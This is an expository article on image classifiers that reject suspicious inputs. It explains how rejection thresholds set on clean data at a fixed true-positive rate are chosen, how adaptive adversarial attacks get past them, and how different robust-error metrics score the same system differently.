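# Scoring classifiers that reject suspicious inputs: robust error at a fixed true-positive rate, and how attacks defeat thresholds set on clean data

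## Classifiers that may decline to answer, and the attacks they face

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier with a reject option, also called abstention, can also return no answer. Engineers have studied such systems since the 1950s, mainly as a way to pass hard cases to a person. More recently, machine learning researchers have tried rejection as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier err. They often report the error rate on accepted inputs, with the rejection threshold set so that the system accepts nearly all correctly classified ordinary inputs. How informative this error rate is depends heavily on the attacker's goal in the test.

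Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). A neural network for this task takes in the pixel values and computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) also takes as its starting point, turns the logits $h_1(x), \dots, h_K(x)$ into class probabilities:

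$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(h_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(h_j(x))}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax then gives cat about 0.78, dog about 0.11 and the rest about 0.01 each, so the prediction is "cat" with confidence 0.78. With ten classes, the confidence cannot fall below 0.1, the value it takes when all the logits are equal. Softmax makes the outputs sum to one, but predictions made with confidence 0.78 are not necessarily right 78% of the time.

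### Chow's rule

The theory of rejection goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. In his 1957 paper, reprinted with his 1970 paper in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a machine that knows $c$ characters has $c+1$ possible decisions, one for each character and one to reject. Each outcome has a weight, which is largest for a misreading, smaller for a rejection and smallest for a correct reading. Different misreadings may also have different weights, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. The best machine has the lowest expected weight. For users who regard all misreadings as equally bad, Chow offered a second criterion, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

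Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give the rule in its modern form. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of the best available answer on input $x$, and let $c$ now stand for a fixed cost of rejecting. The optimal system answers when $r(x) \le c$ and rejects when $r(x) > c$. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing, the expected loss is simply the chance of being wrong,

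$$r(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x),$$

and the rule becomes a threshold on the largest class probability: reject whenever it is below $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with $c = 0.2$, where the system answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. Whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. If rejecting is expensive enough the option goes unused; with ten classes, a cost of 0.9 or more means that even a blind guess is no worse than silence.

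A classifier can lower its error rate by leaving some inputs unanswered. If it gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, and a threshold rejects 60 images that include 30 of those errors, the error rate falls from 5% on all the images to about 2.1% on the remaining 940. The threshold also rejects 30 images that the classifier had right. Varying the threshold traces out what *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) calls the error-reject curve.

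When the probabilities are correct, the threshold also determines how many correct answers are discarded for each additional error prevented. At $c = 0.2$, borderline inputs are wrong one time in five, so rejecting a hundred more of them prevents twenty errors and discards eighty correct answers. At a threshold of 0.95, preventing one more error discards nineteen correct answers. In an optimal system, the error rate can therefore be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell used this fact in a 1972 paper, also in Agrawala's volume, to estimate error from unlabeled test samples. They found that the estimate was too low when they had to estimate the distributions' parameters from data.

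That finding points to a weakness in the theory. Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, as Franc and Paplham stress, but a trained network only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class as a remedy. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues list the usual reasons a model is uncertain: overlapping classes, mislabelled training examples, a shift between the training data and the data in use, and rare objects. None of these involves an attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities and chooses the input accordingly.

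### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a natural input $x$, under a chosen measure of distance. Some papers also require that the classifier was right about $x$. The distance $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Under the most common measure, the $L_\infty$ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is $8/255$, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value in the image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

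The budget is small because the definition requires that the change leave the input's true class the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a highly limited model of real attackers, who have no particular reason to keep their changes within a norm bound. They argue that this attack model is well defined and that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

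An evaluation must also state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this access and may only be able to send queries and see the predicted probabilities, or just the predicted class. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

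The usual white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the budget, computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats. In the notation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, one step is

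$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}), y))\big),$$

where $y$ is the true class, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal S$ the set of permitted perturbations. The loss $L$ is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Raising it therefore means pushing the true class down. Which wrong class comes out on top, and with what confidence, is incidental to this objective.

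Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, write it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta; w),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds a damaging perturbation for each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $w$ so that the network classifies the perturbed image correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

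A defence can also look robust because the attacker's search has failed. Gradient masking leaves the attacker with gradients that don't help the search, so PGD misses adversarial examples that still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can find them by querying the model or optimising a different loss. An attack designed with knowledge of the entire defence is called an adaptive attack, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues regard it as the most important part of any evaluation. They consider it insufficient to run existing attacks at their default settings, because those attacks were tuned against earlier defences. They object even more strongly to tests in which the attacker does not know that a defence exists. Carlini and David Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even then. They later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly,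 and they discourage others from citing the paper to support such tests.

### Why refusing looked attractive

Adversarial training makes classifiers only partly robust. The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks progress by running AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on each submitted model. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks when AutoAttack seems to overestimate a model's robustness. The leaderboard's main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026. For CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, the best of its 98 models had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images. The average robust accuracy was 53.44%. Small networks trained with little compute remain near that average. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the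 Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reported 50.45% for a fast form of adversarial training, with the same perturbation limit and attack.

Even the best model on the list gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. It misclassifies about 6% of unperturbed images, and perturbations too small to confuse most viewers make it misclassify roughly another 18%. More computing power seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best model reached 74% in 2024, fitted curves relating robustness to model size, data and data quality. The curves flatten near 90%, and the researchers estimate that matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. These figures extrapolate from one family of training methods, and a better method could change them.

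Against this background, refusing looks like the easier job. To classify an attacked picture of a horse correctly, a network must recover "horse" from pixels that somebody has chosen to conceal it. To reject the picture, a system need only register that something is wrong with it. (Whether detection really is easier is a theoretical question, and the answer is less encouraging than the intuition.)

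Rejection also seemed likely to preserve accuracy on ordinary images. The 98 models in Bunzel's survey average 87.49% accuracy on clean images, about 7.6 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. Adding a separate check to an ordinary classifier does not change the classifier's predictions, so the only loss is the clean inputs that the check rejects by mistake.

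Training a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples may also help against attacks not anticipated in training. Stutz and colleagues point out that adversarial training teaches the network to be confident throughout the permitted perturbation budget but does not specify how it should behave outside it. Adversarial examples often exist just beyond that budget or under a different norm. The researchers argue that extending low confidence to such inputs is more sensible than extending a confident label.

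Some attacked images no longer have a correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of AutoAttack's output. A benchmark that still uses the original label marks a careful human wrong on these images. When an image has become ambiguous, declining to answer is arguably the best response, and a classifier without a reject option cannot do so.

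### Rejectors and detectors

A system can decide what to refuse by putting a threshold on the classifier's winning output, or by training a second neural network on all of the classifier's outputs to accept or reject its answers. Both approaches predate the work on adversarial examples. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, by Garris and Wilson at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared them on hand-printed text.

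A rejector, in the narrow sense, uses the classifier's own confidence to decide whether to refuse an input, while a detector computes a separate score. Detectors of adversarial examples may use the image itself or the classifier's internal layers, and they may run before the classifier or alongside it. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use "rejector" more broadly, for any function that triggers a refusal, whatever information it uses.

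Seen from outside, the two designs are the same kind of object. Write $s(x)$ for the score, oriented so that high values mean "looks normal", and $\tau$ for the threshold. The whole system is then

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau, \\ \arg\max_k p_k(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A rejector uses the confidence $\max_k p_k(x)$ as $s(x)$, while a detector uses some other function. Both turn a classifier with $K$ classes into a system with $K+1$ possible outputs, one of which is "reject", as in Chow's check reader.

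Because the system may withhold a wrong prediction, the attacker needs an $x'$ within the budget that is misclassified and also satisfies $s(x') \ge \tau$. Standard PGD optimizes only for misclassification, while an adaptive attack on the combined system optimizes for both. The second condition is harder to meet when $\tau$ is higher, and researchers usually choose $\tau$ using only clean images.

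## Setting the threshold from clean data

Chow's rule derives the threshold τ from the penalty for a rejection. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually don't specify that penalty. Instead, they decide how many correct answers the system may reject and choose τ to match. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that the system accepts, so a threshold at 99% TPR rejects about 1% of them.

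### A low quantile of clean confidence

Take a set of images that played no part in training, and keep the $n$ images that the classifier labels correctly. Sort their confidences from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. For a target rate $\beta$, the threshold is

$$\tau = s_{(m+1)}, \qquad m = \lfloor (1-\beta)\,n \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The system rejects only confidences below τ, so it rejects at most $m$ of the $n$ images. With $\beta = 0.99$, τ is roughly the 1% quantile of the confidences, the value that 1% of them fall below.

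Stutz and colleagues set the threshold using the last 1,000 images of each test set. They sort the confidences and pick the threshold that accepts at least 99% of the correctly classified images. They attack the first 1,000 test images and measure clean error on the first 9,000, so no image used to set the threshold is also used for evaluation. If the network classifies 900 of the 1,000 held-out images correctly, $m$ is 9 and τ is the tenth-lowest confidence among those 900, regardless of the confidences of the 100 misclassified images.

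The resulting thresholds differ widely between networks. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from street photographs, τ at 99% TPR was 0.78 for an ordinary network and 0.27 for a network trained only on attacked images. The second network classified some clean images correctly but with low confidence, so only a low threshold could keep them. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.27 would make sense if a rejection were 73% as bad as an error. Nobody chose that ratio, which follows from the network's confidences and the 99% target. Using a threshold of 0.5 for both networks would be no fairer, since it would reject more than 1% of the second network's correct answers and less than 1% of the ordinary network's.

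Stutz and his co-authors value this procedure because it uses no attacked images. A threshold tuned on attacked images would suit the attack that produced them, so a comparison of two defences would depend on which attack each had been tuned against. Two detectors in the same experiments ended in a small classifier that the researchers trained separately for every type of attack. Stutz and his co-authors regard this as an advantage over the methods that used only clean images to set τ. The drawback of setting the threshold on clean data is that it doesn't show how high an attacked image can score.

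### The case against the area under the curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of clean images the system accepts against the share of attacked images it accepts. Many detection papers reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one.

Stutz and colleagues reject AUC because most of the area comes from thresholds that nobody would use. A system that rejects 30% of the clean images it classified correctly is useless for most purposes, yet its performance at that threshold counts as much toward AUC as its performance when it rejects 1%. The part of the curve above 99% TPR can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so two systems can behave very differently in that range and still have almost the same AUC.

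In two of their comparisons, the network with the larger area let more attacked images through at 99% TPR. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they compared adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images with confidence-calibrated training, which teaches a network to have low confidence on attacked images. The calibrated network had the larger area, 0.99 against 0.97, but 6.9% of the attacked images got past it with a wrong label, against 1.0% for the other network. On SVHN, the calibrated network had a slightly smaller area than the network trained only on attacked images, 0.70 against 0.73, but it let fewer attacked images through, 35.5% against 42.1%.

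The MNIST reversal has a second cause. In these experiments the AUC compares clean images only with attacks that changed the label, so it does not measure how often attacks succeed. Before any rejection, the error rate under attack was 48.9% for the calibrated network and 7.2% for the other, but the AUC does not reflect this difference.

The researchers also tried to find τ by interpolating between points on the ROC curve. This distorted the results, especially near 100% TPR, so they went back to sorting the confidences.

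They repeated the main experiments at 98% and 95% TPR and concluded that the gain in robustness was too small to justify the extra rejections. The results support this conclusion for the type of attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images that got past the calibrated network fell only from 59.9% at 99% TPR to 57.4% at 95%. For attacks that change just a few pixels, the result at one rate is a poor predictor of the result at the next. On SVHN, the share of these that got past the network trained on the equal mix fell from 70.0% at 99% TPR to 54.0% at 98% and 34.8% at 95%.

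### Two meanings of "positive"

In the definition of TPR above, a positive is a clean input. Much of the work on detectors uses the opposite convention. The detector looks for attacks, so an attacked input is the positive, just as an infected patient is the positive in a medical test. Every term then changes places:

| Event | If clean inputs are positives | If attacked inputs are positives |
|---|---|---|
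| The system accepts a clean input | True positive | True negative |
| The system rejects a clean input | False negative | False positive |
| The system accepts an attacked input | False positive | False negative |
| The system rejects an attacked input | True negative | True positive |

In detector papers, a false-positive rate of 1% usually means that the researcher set the detector to reject 1% of clean inputs, which resembles 99% TPR. Stutz and colleagues use the term for a result, so their 1% means that 1% of attacked images got through with a wrong label.

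Even after translation, the rates may not match, because detector papers may count all clean inputs, not only the correctly classified ones. In *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) set their thresholds to reject 10% of clean images, without saying whether the classifier labeled them correctly. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of clean images and such a threshold rejects half of its errors. Those errors account for 7.5 of the 10 percentage points rejected. The other 2.5 points are correct answers, about 3% of all correct answers, so the TPR is 97%, not 90%.

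### Rejections that the true-positive rate leaves out

The same difference in counting means that a TPR does not reveal how many clean inputs a system rejects in total. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs and $q$ the share of its clean errors that fall below τ. The clean rejection rate is then

$$(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,a + q\,(1-a).$$

At 95% TPR and 85% accuracy, the first term is 4.25%. The second term can range from 0% to 15%, depending on how often the classifier is confident when it is wrong.

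Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) report both quantities in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. Like Stutz and his co-authors, they set thresholds on the last 1,000 test images, but they allowed the system to reject 5% of the correctly classified images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold rejected 13.0% of all clean test images, and a network with confidence-calibrated training rejected 9.1%.

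Their figures for the adversarially trained networks, with and without a threshold, make it possible to work out which images the system rejected, provided that the underlying network was the same in both cases:

| Dataset | Target for correct images | Correct images rejected | Misclassified images rejected | All clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.1% | 63% | 1.8% |
| SVHN | 5% | 5.3% | 54% | 8.9% |
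| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 7.1% | 46% | 13.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier had misclassified slightly more than half of the rejected images. Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject misclassified images, and a user would generally agree. But anyone who handles the rejected images, for example by passing them to a person, must plan for 13% of the traffic rather than 5%. The gap can be wider for less accurate classifiers, such as adversarially trained ones.

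Some systems have no threshold to adjust. In the same comparison, the method by Sheikholeslami and colleagues trains the network with an extra output class that means "reject". It rejected 2.07% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and practically none on MNIST or SVHN. Its robustness was therefore measured at a different TPR from that of the other methods, which all rejected about 5% or 1% of the clean inputs they classified correctly.

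### Sampling error

The CIFAR-10 row of the table also shows a threshold that rejected 7.1% of correct images instead of the intended 5%. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because τ comes from a limited number of images.

In the earlier example, τ rejects nine of 900 correctly classified held-out images, or 1%. This is an estimate of the share of all correctly classified images, including future ones, that τ would reject. A 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.5% to 1.9%. The interval is this wide because the estimate depends on the few lowest confidences in the sample, and another sample of 900 would contain different ones. With 9,000 correctly classified images, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

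A threshold set for 99% TPR may therefore have a true TPR close to 98%. This often makes little difference, but for the few-pixel attacks on SVHN, moving from one rate to the other changed the result on attacked images by 16 percentage points.

Sampling error probably does not fully explain the CIFAR-10 discrepancy. With about 850 correct held-out images and a 5% target, the true rate should usually lie between 3.7% and 6.6%. Either this was an unlucky draw, or the held-out images differed somewhat from the rest, or the two sets of figures come from different training runs. Whatever the cause, the TPR measured on fresh clean images is more informative than the target.

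### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a held-out sample into a guarantee without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use it to build classifiers with a reject option. The basic step is to score how strange each example looks and to see where a new example ranks among the old ones. If low confidence is the measure of strangeness, the rank of a new image $x$ among $n$ correctly classified held-out images gives the p-value

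$$p(x) = \frac{|\{j : s_j \le s(x)\}| + 1}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few held-out images had a confidence as low as that of $x$. For a target TPR of 99%, the system rejects $x$ when $p(x) \le 0.01$.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. If a new, correctly classified clean image is exchangeable with the 900 held-out ones, its confidence is equally likely to occupy any of the 901 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. The ordinary rule sets τ at the tenth-lowest held-out confidence, so it rejects the new image if it ranks among the lowest ten, which has probability 10/901, or about 1.11%. The conformal rule sets τ one image lower, at the ninth-lowest held-out confidence, which reduces the probability to 9/901, just under 1%.

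This guarantee is an average over all possible held-out sets. For the one set actually in use, the true rejection rate can be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues criticise earlier work for ignoring this problem, which arises whenever the held-out set stays fixed. A correct statement about a fixed set must give both a limit on the rate and the probability that the limit holds. In the example, a researcher who wants to be at least 95% sure that τ rejects no more than 1% of correct answers has to lower τ to the fourth-lowest of the 900 confidences. The usual 99% TPR threshold omits this adjustment, which would make it reject fewer suspicious inputs.

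Their own theorem limits wrong answers and not the rejection of clean inputs. In a problem with two classes, a conformal predictor outputs a set of labels that omits the true one with a chosen probability $\eta$. The system answers when the set contains exactly one label and rejects otherwise. An empty set always omits the true label and a set of both labels never does, so the error rate on the accepted inputs is

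$$\frac{\eta - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

If $\eta$ is 5%, and 1% of the sets are empty while half contain one label, the system errs on 8% of the inputs it accepts. A user who took $\eta$ for the error rate on accepted inputs would underestimate it.

Neither guarantee covers an input that an attacker has chosen. Exchangeability requires that swapping the new image with any held-out image leave the probabilities unchanged. An attacked image violates this requirement because the attacker searched for it after the threshold was set and kept a version with a wrong label and a confidence above τ. Its rank depends on the success of that search, so the 901 possible ranks are no longer equally likely. The 1% limit on rejecting correct answers still applies to clean images, but it never restricted how many attacked images the system accepts. The limit on wrong answers fails for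 attacked images, and their error rate can reach 100%.

Adding attacked images to the held-out set would not restore the guarantee. These images would be exchangeable with future attacked images only if future attackers ran the same search against the same threshold. But adding them changes the threshold, and an attacker who knows the new threshold can search again.

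## Counting errors when some inputs are rejected

A classifier with a rejection threshold can label an image correctly, label it incorrectly or reject it. An attacker can also alter an image in many ways, and the outcome can differ between versions. To report a single error rate, a researcher has to decide which outcomes count as errors and how many images to divide by. Researchers have made different choices, and the resulting error rates can differ by 15 percentage points for the same network, threshold and attacks.

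In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, the classifier labels 900 correctly. A threshold set at 99% TPR rejects 9 of those 900 and 60 of the 100 misclassified images. For each image, an attacker then searches within the perturbation budget for a version that the system accepts and mislabels.

| Clean image | Number of images | With an accepted wrong answer, clean or attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 891 | 300 |
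| Correct, rejected | 9 | 3 |
| Misclassified, accepted | 40 | 40 |
| Misclassified, rejected | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 363 |

The attacker doesn't need to change the 40 images in the third row, because the system already gives wrong answers to them. Of the 69 images that the system rejects when clean, the attacker gets 23 accepted with a wrong label. We assume that the system also rejects the attacked versions of the other 46.

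### Standard robust error

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network predicts before any threshold applies, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For $N$ test images $x_n$ with true classes $y_n$, the standard robust error is

$$\mathrm{RErr} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n].$$

The maximum is 1 if any permitted perturbation, including no change at all, produces a wrong label. The error is therefore the number of test images that the network gets wrong in at least one permitted version, divided by the total number of test images. The robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is one minus this error.

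Suppose that, without a threshold, the attacker could change the label of 500 of the 900 correctly classified images. Adding the 100 images that are misclassified without an attack gives a standard robust error of 600/1,000, or 60%. Because this figure is computed without the threshold, it counts as errors the 197 images on which the attacker can change the label but cannot get the wrong label accepted.

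### Thresholded robust error

Stutz and colleagues adapted the formula to a system that rejects. With $s(x)$ as the confidence, their thresholded robust error is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\; s(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n]}{\sum_{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[s(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}.$$

The numerator is the number of images with at least one version that the system accepts and gets wrong. The denominator is the number of images with at least one version that the system accepts. When τ is 0, the system accepts everything, so the formula reduces to the standard one.

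Nobody can check every permitted perturbation, so the researchers compute the score from two versions of each image, the clean image $x_n$ and the most confident adversarial example $\tilde{x}_n$ that any of their attacks found:

$$\frac{\sum_{n}\max\{\mathbb{1}[f(x_n)\neq y_n]\,\mathbb{1}[s(x_n)\ge\tau],\;\mathbb{1}[f(\tilde{x}_n)\neq y_n]\,\mathbb{1}[s(\tilde{x}_n)\ge\tau]\}}{\sum_{n}\max\{\mathbb{1}[s(x_n)\ge\tau],\;\mathbb{1}[s(\tilde{x}_n)\ge\tau]\}}$$

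In the example, the numerator is 363. The denominator is 954, the sum of the 931 images that the system accepts when clean and the 23 that it accepts only after the attack. The score is 363/954, or 38.1%.

Those 23 images fall into the two special cases that Stutz and colleagues discuss. For 3 of them, the network classifies the clean image correctly but the system rejects it, then accepts the attacked version with a wrong label. For the other 20, the network misclassifies the clean image and the system rejects it, but the attacker raises the confidence in a wrong class until the system accepts. Both cases count in the numerator and the denominator. The second is easy to overlook because the label was already wrong before the attack, but without the attack the threshold would have kept the wrong answer from the user.

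The two-version formula gives an upper bound on the exact score if the attack is perfect. A perfect attack finds every accepted wrong answer, so the numerator is exact. The denominator may be too small, because the attack searches only for confident wrong answers, and some of the 46 images outside the denominator may have a version that the system would accept with the right label. The exact score is therefore between 36.3% (363/1,000), if all 46 do, and 38.1%, if none do. If the attack is imperfect, the numerator may also be too small, and the formula may no longer give an upper bound.

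### Robust error with detection

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, and Chen and colleagues use a score that always divides by all the images. With $g(x)$ as the output of the whole system, as before, and $\bot$ for "reject", the robust error with detection on a test set is

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_{\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\Big\{\mathbb{1}[g(x_n)\neq y_n],\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[g(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}]\Big\}.$$

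The first term is 1 if the system misclassifies or rejects the clean image. The second is 1 if the attacker can perturb the image so that the system accepts and misclassifies it. Rejecting a perturbed image does not count as an error, however small the perturbation. Tramèr counts rejected clean images as errors to rule out a system that rejects everything.

In the example, the system fails on 109 clean images: the 100 that the network misclassifies and the 9 correctly classified ones that the threshold rejects. The attacker adds 300 failures, from the first row of the table. The 23 images that the threshold rejects when clean but accepts after the attack are already among the 109, so they aren't counted again. The total is 409 failures out of 1,000 images, or 40.9%.

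The 46 images that the system rejects both when clean and when attacked account for the whole difference between the two scores. Let $A$ be the share of all images with an accepted wrong answer, here 0.363, and let $b$ be the share that the system rejects in both versions, here 0.046. The thresholded robust error is $A/(1-b)$ and the robust error with detection is $A+b$. The difference is

$$(A+b)-\frac{A}{1-b}=\frac{b\,(1-A-b)}{1-b},$$

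which is never negative. For the same system, images and attack, the robust error with detection is therefore at least as high as the thresholded robust error. The two are equal if every clean image that the system rejects has an attacked version that it accepts and gets wrong.

### What rejecting an image does to each score

If the threshold had rejected none of the 100 misclassified images, the system would have given 40 more wrong answers, so the thresholded robust error would have risen from 38.1% to 403/994, or 40.5%. The robust error with detection would have stayed at 40.9%, because it counts a misclassified clean image as an error whether or not the system rejects it. Only the thresholded score gives a system credit for withholding its own mistakes.

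That credit can be very large. For example, a classifier might label only 600 of 1,000 images correctly. A threshold that meets a 99% TPR target might reject 6 of the 600 and all 400 misclassified images. If the attacker never gets a wrong answer accepted, the thresholded robust error is 0/594, while the robust error with detection is 40.6%.

Any score that divides by the number of accepted inputs has this property. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) evaluates classifiers by their accuracy on the inputs they accept, and notes that a classifier that rejects everything would meet its conditions. It therefore prefers, among the classifiers that reach the required accuracy, the one that rejects fewer inputs. *Learning to Verify* (2026) likewise considers the quality of the predictions and the share of inputs answered together.

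Results from Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show how much the denominator matters on clean images alone. Multiplying the accuracy on accepted images by the share accepted gives the share of all images that a system answers correctly:

| System | Correct, of accepted clean images | Clean images rejected | Correct, of all clean images | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no threshold | 84.8% | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% |
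| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 90.6% | 13.0% | 78.8% | 50.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 93.2% | 9.1% | 84.7% | 27.7% |
| Extra "reject" class | 88.1% | 2.1% | 86.3% | 46.7% |

The adversarially trained network without a threshold ranks last of the four in the first column and second in the third. Adding a threshold raised its accuracy on accepted images by almost six percentage points but lowered the share of all images it classified correctly by six points. A threshold can never raise that share, because it only removes predictions.

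The last column gives robust accuracy with detection (one minus the robust error with detection) under the type of attack used in training. The threshold raised it by 2.4 points, even though rejecting some correctly classified clean images turned them into errors. The attacker could probably already get wrong answers on many of those low-confidence images, so rejecting them added few errors. Confidence-calibrated training has the highest accuracy on accepted clean images but the lowest robust accuracy with detection. The difference in denominators explains only part of that reversal, since the first column also involves no attacker.

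Chen and colleagues also combine the accuracy on accepted clean images and the share accepted into one number, their harmonic mean. The extra reject class scores highest, at 92.8%, followed by calibrated training at 92.0%, adversarial training without a threshold at 91.8%, and adversarial training with a threshold at 88.7%. The harmonic mean gives both quantities equal weight, but a user for whom a wrong answer is much worse than no answer would choose different weights.

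### Counting only attacks on correctly classified images

Another approach is to measure how often the attacker defeats the system only on images that the network classified correctly. In the example, this happens on 300 of the 891 accepted images and 3 of the 9 rejected ones, so the attack success rate is 303/900, or 33.7%. The 100 misclassified images don't affect this rate, so a network could misclassify half of the test set and still have an excellent score.

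The false-positive rate of Stutz and colleagues likewise counts only attacks on correctly classified images. For the CIFAR-10 network they trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, this rate was 47.6%, while the thresholded robust error was 62.7%. The 15.1-point difference comes from images that the network misclassified without any attack. It was the same for all six types of attack in their comparison and is close to the network's 15.5% error on accepted clean images.

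The published false-positive rates appear to be shares of all images, not just the correctly classified ones. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a thresholded robust error of 100%, so the attacker succeeded on every image, yet its false-positive rate was 93.0%. The 7-point gap matches the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack, which suggests that the denominator includes those images. This way of counting makes an inaccurate network look better, because the attacker gets no credit for an image that is already misclassified.

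Dividing by the correctly classified images alone removes that benefit. The last column below estimates the result, taking the difference between the two published scores as the share of misclassified images:

| CIFAR-10 network | Largest change per pixel | False-positive rate | Thresholded robust error | Success on correct images (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0.03 | 47.6% | 62.7% | 56% |
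| Calibrated | 0.03 | 59.9% | 68.4% | 65% |
| Equal mix | 0.06 | 78.6% | 93.7% | 93% |
| Calibrated | 0.06 | 83.9% | 92.4% | 92% |

At the smaller budget, the network trained on the equal mix is better by all three measures. At the larger budget, it has a better false-positive rate but is slightly worse by the other two measures. This reversal is weak evidence about the networks, because 1.3 points is only about 13 of the 1,000 attacked images. But a reader comparing only the false-positive rates would have seen a clear 5-point lead for the equal-mix network, which has the higher clean error.

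Adding the clean error to the false-positive rate also misses some of the errors included in the thresholded robust error. In the invented example, 303 attacks on correctly classified images succeed and the system accepts 40 errors on clean images, for a total of 343. The thresholded robust error includes 363. The other 20 are misclassified images that the system rejected until the attacker raised their confidence.

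### Which question each score answers

| Score | Value in the example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robust error | 600/1,000 = 60.0% | On how many images could the attacker cause a wrong label if the system had to answer? |
| Thresholded robust error | 363/954 = 38.1% | Of the images that the system accepts, clean or attacked, how many can end in a wrong answer? |
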